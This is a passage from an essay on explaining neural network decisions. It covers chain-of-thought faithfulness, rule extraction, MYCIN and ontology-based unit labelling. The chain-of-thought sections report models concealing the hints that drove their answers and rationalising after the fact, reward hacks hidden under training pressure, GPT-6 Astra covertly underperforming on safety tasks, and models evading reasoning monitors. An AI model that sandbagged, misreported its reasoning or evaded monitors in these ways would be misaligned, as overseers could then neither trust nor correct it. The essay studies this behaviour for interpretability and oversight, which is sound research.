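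Together with the edited fact about the Eiffel Tower and the Golden Gate feature, this is strong evidence against the claim that networks contain no concepts. Smolensky never made that claim, and Ramsey and colleagues made it only for a kind of network that modern language models may not be. The claim that the concepts are hard to find is much better supported. Probes find only the concepts researchers already suspect are there, and autoencoders give different lists on different runs. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

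Whether networks combine their concepts into arguments depends on the task. The answer about Dallas came from two steps that a person could state and defend, while the answer to 226 − 68 came from many small considerations, with no general rule of subtraction behind them. Both answers were correct, and nothing in the outputs shows this difference. A loan score could be produced either way, so the bank cannot assume that Ana's refusal came from a chain of reasoning that a knowledge layer could put into words. Its engineers would have to trace that decision to find out.

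## Whether a language model's written reasoning is its argument

The complaint that networks cannot argue applies to networks that output labels and scores. A language model is also a neural network, but it can write arguments on any subject. Suppose the bank uses one to decide on loans. The model reads Ana's file and writes that she missed three repayments in the past year, that borrowers with such a record generally default, and that the bank should therefore refuse her. If Ana asks for backing or exceptions, it writes those too, so every row of Toulmin's table is filled. But it is unclear whether any of these sentences contributed to the refusal.

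### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called a *chain of thought*. Some models write one when a user tells them to think step by step. Reasoning models learn to write long ones through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results.

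Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, put the process in two steps. With $x$ for the question, $c$ for the chain of thought and $\hat{y}$ for the answer, the model $M$ first draws the reasoning and then the answer:

$$c \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c)$$

The reasoning can influence the answer because $c$ is an input to the second step. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model working out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model first writes that the third side is 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. When it adds them, the 13 is part of its input, just as Ana's missed repayments were an input to the single unit.

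But the question $x$ is also an input to the second step, so something in it can influence the answer without passing through the reasoning. It can also shape the reasoning without being mentioned there. The written reasoning also records very little of the model's computation. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of its own research, a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes.

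Some of that unrecorded work is planning for later words. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the answer about Dallas, also had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model started the second line, which it then ended with that word. The researchers found such planning in about half the poems they examined. A model could produce an argument in the same way, with the conclusion fixed before it writes premises to fit.

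### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. In the approximate path, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other path computed only the last digit, but did so exactly, with a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95. They closely resemble the rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models.

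The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. When they traced the 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before.

The reply is partly right, because the model did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The model's feature for this fact also works outside arithmetic problems. It helped the model predict the year of a journal's 36th volume, 1995, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction became 1998. But the carried 1 in the reply is invented. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. On this account, its explanations imitate those in its training text, while training shaped its addition in whatever way gave right answers, so the explanations need not match how it adds.

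Barez and colleagues count the case among the failures of chain of thought, but strictly speaking it isn't one, because the model wrote its explanation after the answer. The explanation therefore couldn't affect the answer, as reasoning written beforehand can.

In a second example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. It had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which leads to 4, but the trace showed that it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model computed the root and gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

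In the cosine case, the written steps lead to the answer and would convince a reader who knew nothing about cosines, but the model included the main premise only because the conclusion required it.

### The hint test

Tracing of this kind requires access to the inside of the model. A cheaper method needs only its inputs and outputs. Researchers put a question to the model and record the answer, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different option. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that option and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. The result is a rate:

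$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all answers that switched to the cued option}}$$

Turpin et al. introduced the approach in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. According to Barez and colleagues, one cue was the order of the answer options in the prompt, which always put the correct answer in the same place, for example at B. The models often followed this pattern on the next question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the order and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

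Chen et al. at Anthropic ran the test on reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions from MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that, in the same study, chains that left out the hint were longer than chains that mentioned it, so a chain's length is not a sign that it discloses what influenced the answer. It also reports that when Chen et al. used reinforcement learning to teach a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) adds that models in this reinforcement learning experiment often made up a justification for the wrong answer.

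Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The overall rate was 69.7%, much higher than in 2025, but it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied a good deal with the kind of hint but hardly at all with model size.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
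| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models' written reasoning acknowledged hints most often when they suggested cheating and least often when they involved ordinary social pressure. This is a problem for the bank's inspector, because a prejudice about neighbourhoods is unlikely to look like cheating.

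These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here against 39% in 2025, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The rates also depend on how acknowledgement is judged. For the professor hint, a procedure that began by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes" gave 97.3%, while another language model, asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave the 53.9% in the table. The written reasoning can evidently mention the professor without accurately reflecting how much the professor's opinion influenced the answer.

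Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If the bank sends Ana only the final answer, she may never see the part of the reasoning that explains what happened.

For the stronger models released later in 2026, some of the evidence comes from their ordinary work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an OpenAI report on what amounts to an accidental hint test. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on capabilities. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the tasks were described as safety research, and 16% when they were described as capabilities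 work. OpenAI had first noticed the problem in its researchers' own sessions with the model, and in most of those the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do less. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. That may be so, but the description still changed the model's work, and this effect was mostly not visible in its chain of thought.

Reading the reasoning can even make a checker worse at finding violations. In a British government simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of them. When the records included the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. OpenAI has not explained the difference or said how many records there were, so the figures deserve some caution. Plausible reasoning could have led the checker to accept actions it would otherwise have flagged,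 but the checker might also handle long documents badly.

### Leaving out and making up

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. A chain of thought has to omit things because it describes a computation spread over a whole network in a few paragraphs. In their own version of the test, on three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed. They then put the failures through other tests of whether the chain affected the answer. One replaces the whole chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. Another does the same check after training the model to forget a single reasoning step. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful chains passed.

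They also used mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. The part of the hint's effect that travels through the text is, in essence,

$$P(\hat{y} = h \mid x, c_h) - P(\hat{y} = h \mid x, c)$$

where $h$ is the hinted answer, $c$ the reasoning the model wrote without the hint and $c_h$ the reasoning it wrote with it. The question $x$ has no hint in either term, so any difference must come from the text. Zaman and Srivastava found that chains which never mentioned the hint could still carry part of its influence. In those cases the written steps did help to produce the answer, although the hint had helped to produce the steps.

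Their third experiment sampled up to 128 chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. For the professor hint, one model's estimated chance reached nearly 90% with 16 chains. For hints in metadata or in visual marks, extra chains made little difference. They interpret the professor result as only incompleteness, since the model can mention the professor but does not always do so.

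They are right that an omission does not make the rest of a chain false, but this matters less to someone who has to rely on the chain. Ana gets one letter, not sixteen, and if the model lowered her score because of her postcode but wrote only about her repayments, the inspector would still want the missing part, even though what the letter does say may be faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain need not report every internal computation, but they require it to include every cause critical to the answer. That seems the better standard for decisions about people.

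### Training on what the model writes

One remedy is to train models to write better reasoning, but the effect depends on what the training rewards. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined a training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, looking for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it properly. The run was small and was not part of any production model's training.

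During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of hacks became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% means that 100 hacks at the start had become 126 by the end, the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

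OpenAI had warned of the same thing in March 2025. Its researchers found that training directly on the chain of thought could lead a model to hide its intentions, as Windows Central's *Has AI gone rogue?* reports. Google's policy is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon*. That may not be enough, since *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication with public models, found that a common training penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour led to hacks accompanied by reasoning about solving the problem honestly.

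Training a model to disclose cues works better. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge cues that influenced it, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for following a cue to a wrong answer. The rate at which it mentioned the cues rose from 8% to 42% after the first stage and to 94% after the second. In the end, 6% of its responses followed a cue to a wrong answer without mentioning it, compared with 88% for a model that skipped the first stage. Zaman and Srivastava worry that training models to mention cues won't make them accurately explain what drove their answers. Young's figures for the professor hint suggest that a model can do one without the other.

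### When the model needs the text

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model could not have reached the answer without it. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out before writing something. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, calls this the necessity argument and cites experiments in which models struggled to evade monitors on tasks of this kind. Similarly, Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning, but that its performance on hard tasks suffers.

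As the DeepMind researchers themselves point out, the argument shows only that the relevant information must be somewhere in the chain, and a reader still has to recognise it. The argument also depends on how much a model can work out without writing it down. Astra was worse in this respect than the model before it. TNW (2026) reports that monitors had more trouble following its reasoning, at least when Astra was trying to escape them.

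Ana's refusal, based on income, debt and missed repayments, needs no long calculation, since a single unit computed it in one step. A language model could reach such a decision before writing anything, then write three paragraphs that appear to weigh it up. A hard mathematics problem may require pages of working, but the decisions that people most want to contest are often as simple as Ana's.

### A sound argument from a doubtful source

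A good reply to all of this is that an argument should be judged on its merits. If a model writes a valid proof, a proof checker can confirm it, and nobody needs to know what happened inside the model. The proof's origin doesn't matter because a valid proof stays valid whatever else turns out to be true.

The argument in Ana's letter is weaker in kind, because its conclusion is that she is *presumably* too risky, and further facts could defeat it. Her payments might have failed through the bank's own error, or she might have savings that the letter leaves out. How good such an argument is depends on whether its author looked for reasons on both sides, and a model that had already settled on refusal may have written down only the reasons for it. Two applicants with identical records but different postcodes could also receive opposite decisions, each with a respectable argument, and nobody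 could detect the bias by reading either letter alone.

The letter passes the first of the four tests easily, because its premises are in plain words. It usually passes the second as well, since models are good at writing out the step from premises to conclusion. Barez and colleagues describe one exception, in which the model miscalculates the third side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Its answer is right but doesn't follow from the reasoning it wrote.

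Faithfulness, the third test, varies with the model, the task and the influence in question, so the bank would have to measure it for its own decisions. Researchers often don't measure it. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a claim about safety relied on the chain being a true account of the model's reasoning. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. Their definition of faithfulness is slightly confused, because it requires a chain to be logically sound even though they grant that a model can reason badly. A chain that accurately reports bad reasoning is faithful and would be useful to an inspector.

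For the fourth test, the bank can challenge a premise by correcting the three missed repayments in Ana's file to zero and running the model again, or by leaving the file alone and changing the sentence about repayments in the chain of thought. Lanham et al. made the second kind of change to Claude models' reasoning, cutting chains short and inserting mistakes. According to Young's summary, the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. Ana can't make either change herself. She can only write back, and a change of answer may then mean very little, because language models tend to shift towards what the user suggests. If she replies that she is sure the bank has made a mistake, the model may reverse the refusal even though she hasn't disproved any premise.

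## Rules extracted from a network, and what a rule leaves unjustified

The bank can put its reasons into words without a language model. It could keep its deep network and, after training, have engineers derive if-then rules from the network's weights or answers to describe its behaviour. Ana could read such a rule and check whether it applies to her. She might still wonder whether the network really follows the rule, and why a sensible bank would decide that way.

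The idea dates from the 1980s. Gallant's connectionist expert system, described in a 1988 article, learned a network from examples and used it in place of hand-written rules. Its inference engine, MACIE, could draw conclusions from the network, ask the user for key missing facts, and justify its conclusions with if-then rules. The network was a matrix of integers and contained no such rules, so MACIE had to generate them.

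Ana's single unit shows how a rule can be true of a network that doesn't contain it. The bank lends only when the unit's sum is above zero. An income of 30,000 euros and three missed repayments give 2.4 − 2.7 + 0.2 = −0.1 before debt is included, and debt can only lower the sum. So the rule "IF income is at most 30,000 AND missed repayments are at least three THEN refuse" holds for every possible applicant, but it doesn't cover every refusal. If Ana proved that one of her three missed repayments was the bank's mistake, the rule would no longer apply to her, but with her debt the sum would be −0.2 and the bank would still refuse.

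### Three out of four

The number of such rules grows quickly. Suppose a hidden unit in the bank's network has four yes-or-no inputs: missed repayments, heavy debt, a recent job loss and an earlier default. Each yes counts as 1, each weight is 2, and the unit becomes active when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 5. Two yeses give 4 and three give 6, so the unit follows the rule "at least three of the four". Expressing this with AND alone takes four rules, one for each set of three inputs. Expressing "at least five of ten" the same way would take 252 rules.

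Researchers call the compact version an M-of-N rule. Alexander and Mozer (1995), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, give the weights and bias of a unit that computes one. If every input that matters has a weight of $p$ or $-p$, the threshold is

$$\theta = (M - N_{neg} - \tfrac{1}{2})\,p$$

where $N_{neg}$ is the number of inputs that count when the answer is no. In the example, this is (3 − 0 − ½) × 2 = 5. If the fourth input were "has savings", with a weight of −2, a threshold of 3 would give "at least three of: missed repayments, heavy debt, job loss, *no* savings".

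Trained weights are not this tidy, so the MofN method in Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993) groups a unit's incoming links by weight and gives every link in a group the group's average. It then drops the groups that cannot affect whether the unit becomes active, retrains the thresholds and writes out what remains as a rule. One unit had three links of about 6.1 and four of about 1.1. One large link and all four small ones add up to 10.5, while two large ones add up to 12.2. The threshold lay between these sums, so the small links could not affect the result, and the rule required only two of the three large links.

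Towell and Shavlik tested this on DNA. One task was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene. Half of the 106 examples were promoters. They began with rules from the biological literature that were so strict they accepted none of the examples. They turned these rules into a network with units for the concepts in the rules, added weak links so that training could add what the rules lacked, and trained it. They then used MofN to turn the trained network back into rules.

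The extracted rules did about as well as the network on sequences it had not seen. An older approach, which searches for every set of inputs sufficient to activate a unit, produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions and did worse. MofN reduced a network of about 3,000 links to nine rules, though Towell and Shavlik admit these are "somewhat murky". Several still contain weighted sums, which the reader has to calculate as a unit in the network would.

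For explanation, a more important measure is *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the rules $r$ and the network $f$ give the same answer:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the rules and the network agree and 0 when they disagree. On the training examples, MofN's fidelity was 99% for promoters and 93% for a second task, which was to find the boundaries of the stretches of DNA that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. But these averages come almost entirely from cases the network got right. Where the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for the second task.

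That is a serious weakness in an explanation. If the bank's network has refused Ana by mistake, rules like these would probably approve her, so nobody could use them to find out what went wrong. On the second task, MofN's rules were slightly more accurate than the networks on new examples. Towell and Shavlik think extraction removes quirks that a network has picked up from its training examples. This is useful if the bank wants better predictions, but those quirks helped produce the decisions that the rules are supposed to explain.

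### Growing a tree from questions

MofN also needs a network built from rules, whose hidden units start out with names and keep roughly the same meaning through training. The bank's deep network has no named units. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that only needs to feed inputs to a network and read its outputs, so it works on other opaque models too.

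TREPAN produces a decision tree, a flow chart of questions that ends in a decision. For the bank, it would label each past applicant with the network's decision, ignoring whether the person repaid, because the aim is to copy the network. It would pick the question that best separates refusals from approvals, say "three or more missed repayments?", and try adding conditions to turn it into an M-of-N question. Then it would repeat this within each branch.

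An ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs short of examples in the lower branches, and TREPAN avoids this by generating new ones. To choose a question for people with three missed repayments and heavy debt, it creates artificial applicants who fit that description and runs them through the network until it has at least 1,000 cases. It stops splitting a branch when it is highly probable that nearly everyone there gets the same decision. In the experiments, it also stopped growing the tree at 15 questions.

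Craven and Shavlik compared Trepan's trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns directly from the data. All the figures are for examples held back from training.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
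| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were also small. For protein-coding DNA, they used 10 questions on average, while C4.5's used 155. Oddly, the promoter tree matched the correct answer slightly more often (87.6% of the time) than it matched the answer of the network it was meant to describe (85.7%).

### What high fidelity can hide

Fidelity measures how often a rule gives the same answer as the network, whereas faithfulness, the third of the four tests, concerns whether the rule reflects how the network reached that answer. Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone with three or more missed repayments and also everyone from two postcodes. Out of 1,000 applicants, 40 live in those postcodes and have fewer than three missed repayments. The rule "refuse if three or more repayments are missed" then has a fidelity of 96%, but it gets the wrong answer for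 the 40 people refused because of their postcode, and an inspector would want to know about them.

TREPAN's way of growing a tree makes this kind of omission more likely. It expands the branch with the highest value of

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$$

where reach is the estimated share of cases that end up in the branch. A branch that holds 40% of applicants and is wrong about 5% of them scores 0.02. One that holds 2% of applicants and is wrong about half of them scores 0.01, so it has to wait, and the tree may reach its size limit first. This is a reasonable way to raise average fidelity, but it neglects small groups.

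The bank could allow more rules. Towell and Shavlik report that copying a network more accurately generally takes many more of them. When they cut the older method's promoter rules to a few dozen so they could print them, the rules were wrong about a quarter of the time. Craven and Shavlik also expected that some networks would need very large trees. A set of rules that copies a network perfectly may be as hard to read as the network.

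Stan and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Ciatto and colleagues that counted 132 extraction methods, and their own review found that rule sets and decision trees are still the dominant form of explanation. They also found that studies evaluate explanations in very different ways, which makes it hard to say how many rules are now needed for a given level of fidelity. They quote a standard from earlier work that seems sensible. Rules extracted from a large network may never be complete, but they should be sound, meaning that every rule in the set describes the network correctly. The rule about Ana's income and missed repayments meets this standard. The 96% rule also meets it, since everyone with three missed repayments is refused, but it is still misleading because it leaves out postcodes.

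### Asking MYCIN why

If the engineers overcame these problems and found a short set of rules that matched the network perfectly, they would be where the builders of expert systems started, because those programs consisted of rules.

MYCIN, the medical system from the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and how to treat them. *Explanation as a Topic* mentions a later survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for such programs. When MYCIN asked for a piece of information, the doctor could type WHY. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The first WHY brought up a rule that used the answer to decide whether the patient's immune system was suppressed. The second brought up a rule that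 used that conclusion to decide whether the patient was taking steroids, and the third a rule that used steroid use to decide which bacteria might be causing the patient's meningitis. After the consultation, the doctor could ask HOW MYCIN had reached a conclusion, and it named the rule responsible.

Unlike extracted rules, these explanations were faithful, because they showed the rules the program had actually used. But Clancey found that the rules explained little when he tried to teach medical students with them, using a program called GUIDON. One rule was that a patient under eight should not get tetracycline, an antibiotic. The drug binds in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN did not include this reason. Clancey concluded that the justifications for its rules lay outside the rule base. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example, a rule for combining two antibiotics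 that did not mention that the drugs reinforce each other.

Experts can write a rule without having its reasons in mind. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. He thought experts could safely skip these steps because the steps hardly change from one patient to the next.

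MYCIN's rules did not even distinguish medical reasons from other conditions. One rule applied to patients with bacterial meningitis who were over 17 and alcoholic, and pointed to two likely bacteria. Alcoholism is a medical reason because it weakens the body's defences and helps organisms from the throat reach the lungs. The age condition was there only because whoever wrote the rule assumed that children are not alcoholics. A student who took every condition for a medical reason would learn something false. Similarly, a figure such as 0.4 for *E. coli* mixed how probable the diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing a treatment. A reader could not tell which of these the number stood for, which is also a familiar complaint about the weights of neural networks.

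Missing reasons matter most when a case is unusual. Clancey points out that tetracycline won't kill a young child but the infection might. A doctor who knows that the rule against prescribing tetracycline protects teeth can therefore decide to break it. In Toulmin's terms, MYCIN contained the warrant but not the backing, which helps a doctor recognise an exception. Similarly, if Ana's bank knows that its network refuses people with three missed repayments but not why this predicts default, it can't judge whether the rule should apply to someone who missed them while in hospital.

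Supplying the reasons is difficult. Clancey notes that one can always ask for more detail, and explaining the tetracycline rule soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. People are usually satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, but familiar explanations can be wrong. Medical students learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists had discredited this account, but it still helped students remember a useful rule. Ana could likewise be satisfied by a false explanation about missed repayments.

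Clancey later became more cautious about what a justification achieves. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) describes justifications as rationales written after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

### A program written from its reasons

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) addresses the same problem in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The original program's explanations were English translations of its code. They showed that the program had set the "factor of reduction" for high blood calcium to 0.75, but not why high calcium required a lower dose. Swartout compares this to following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

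Swartout objected to the easy fix of storing a prepared explanation beside each piece of code, because a programmer can change the code without updating the explanation, which then no longer matches what the program does.

XPLAIN instead used an automatic programmer, software that wrote the advisor and recorded the steps it took. It drew on two stores of knowledge. The *domain model* held facts about causes: low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm. The *domain principles* held general methods. One, in simplified form, was that if a finding adds to a drug's harmful effect, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose if it is present.

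The automatic programmer searched the model for findings that fitted this principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each. When a doctor asked why the finished program asked for the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN used the record to give the causal chain from potassium to fibrillation. That explanation would pass the first three of the four tests because it is in medical terms, includes the step from finding to dose, and cites causal facts that shaped the program. A mistake in the model could produce both a bad check and a bad reason for it, and a doctor who read the reason might notice the mistake.

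XPLAIN also had gaps in what it could justify. The developer had to supply any numerical weights the program needed, so XPLAIN could not explain their values. Its explanations went beyond the rules to the medical facts in its domain model, but it did not contain the research that supported those facts.

No one can justify rules extracted from a trained network in quite the same way. XPLAIN's automatic programmer could record the reasons it worked from, but gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce errors and records no reasons. In Towell and Shavlik's promoter network, for example, some of the biologists' original rules concerned the twist of the DNA helix and were based on a hypothesis about how a protein binds to it. The extracted rules showed that the network had learned to ignore these rules, which Towell and Shavlik took as evidence that the twist matters less than the hypothesis suggests.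 But the result showed only that the network could sort 106 sequences without them. Biologists still had to determine whether the hypothesis was wrong.

An extracted rule therefore summarizes how a network behaves, and its fidelity measures how well it does so. If the bank extracts "three missed repayments, so refuse", it still needs support for that step from elsewhere, perhaps from default records, a law or an account of why people who miss payments go on to default. Such support could give Ana a good reason to accept the rule, but it would not explain how the network came to follow it.

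## Naming hidden units with concepts from an ontology

Algorithms like TREPAN extract rules that connect a network's inputs to its outputs but leave its hidden units unnamed. If an engineer traces Ana's refusal to hidden unit 212, the bank still can't give her a reason. Concept induction, a post hoc method, names such a unit with a concept from an ontology, which is one form of the knowledge matching that Futia and Vetrò called for. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it works on the network's own units, and a program chooses the names.

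### Oaks, maples and warehouses

Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, started from the problem that rules extracted from a network are often too numerous to read. Suppose two rules differ only in that one requires an oak and the other a maple. If an ontology lists both as kinds of tree, a program can replace them with one rule about trees. But the new rule also covers birches, and neither of the original rules shows what the network does with those.

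To find such general terms, they used DL-Learner, a program that searches for a *class expression* that fits one set of examples but not another. A class expression is a description built from the classes and relations in an ontology, such as "contains a road" or "contains no floor". They used the SUMO ontology, which has about 25,000 general terms, and photographs from ADE20K, a collection where people have listed the objects in each picture.

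The first test used three photographs of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones. DL-Learner returned ten expressions that separated them. Some repeated the annotations, such as "contains a window". Others used broader classes from SUMO, such as "contains a transitway", which covers roads. Sarker and colleagues used the collection's own scene labels in place of a network's outputs. The test showed that the search could describe the difference between two sets of pictures, and they planned to apply the search to hidden units later.

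### One unit, step by step

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, used concepts from an ontology to name hidden units in ResNet50V2, an image-recognition network. They trained it to sort ADE20K photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, street and skyscraper, and it classified 86% of the validation photographs correctly. Its last hidden layer has 64 units.

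1. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded the unit's activation for each. The highest was 10.90.
2. Photographs that reached at least 80% of this maximum (8.72) became the positive examples, and those at 20% or below (2.18) became the negative ones. They ignored the rest.
3. A program matched the name of every object in the photographs to a class with the same spelling, in a hierarchy of about 2 million classes drawn from Wikipedia.
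4. ECII, a faster and less exact program than DL-Learner, searched for the class expression that best separated the two sets. Its answer was "cross walk".
5. They searched Google Images for "cross_walk" and ran 186 of the results through the network. Unit 1 was active for 165 of them, or 88.7%, and for 28.9% of the pictures they had found with other units' labels.

They called a label *confirmed* if the unit was active for at least 80% of the new pictures that matched it.

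In step 4, the ideal expression $E$ would follow from the ontology and the object lists, together called $K$, for every positive example in $P$ and for no negative example in $N$. Usually no expression manages this, so ECII ranks the candidates by *coverage*, the share of all the examples that an expression puts on the right side:

$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : K \models E(p)\}| + |\{n \in N : K \not\models E(n)\}|}{|P \cup N|}$$

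The symbol $\models$ means that the statement after it follows logically from $K$. Suppose 20 past applicants activate the bank's unit 212 strongly and another 20 hardly activate it. If 18 of the first group have missed a repayment and 15 of the second group have not, the expression "has missed a repayment" has a coverage of (18 + 15)/40 = 0.825.

A high coverage score was weak evidence that a label described its unit correctly. Every label Dalal and colleagues obtained had a coverage above 0.96, including labels that failed completely on new pictures. The label "plank, casserole" scored 0.998, but its unit was active for only 3.8% of the new pictures of planks and casseroles, slightly less than for other pictures. A likely reason is that the positive sets were much smaller than the negative ones. If 5 photographs activate a unit strongly and 995 do not, an expression that fits no photograph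 has a coverage of 0.995.

### How many labels held up

Of the 64 units, 14 were never active, and 20 of the other 50 received a confirmed label. Dalal and colleagues then tested these 20 labels on held-out pictures, using the Mann-Whitney U test. It ranks all the pictures by how strongly they activate the unit and checks whether those that match the label rank higher than chance would explain. Nineteen labels passed, and "building" failed.

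However, confirmation is a weaker standard than the study suggests. The study describes a unit as active only when it reaches 80% of its maximum activation. Unit 1 supposedly did so for 43 of the 47 held-back pictures of crosswalks, which would put its average activation for all 47 at about 8 or more, but the reported average is 4.17. A follow-up study by some of the same researchers lists the same percentages for other units under "above zero", so confirmation evidently counted any activation above zero. By that standard, the unit labelled "central reservation" was active for 96% of the matching pictures, but also for 85% of the others.

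*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compares concept induction with two other sources of labels for the same units. One is CLIP-Dissect, which chooses from 20,000 common English words using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture. The other is GPT-4, which was given lists of the objects in the positive and negative photographs and asked what set the positive photographs apart.

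| Source of labels | Units with a confirmed label | Distinct confirmed labels | Units that passed the statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |

(One of GPT-4's two failures looks like a misprint, because the reported z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, not 0.164.)

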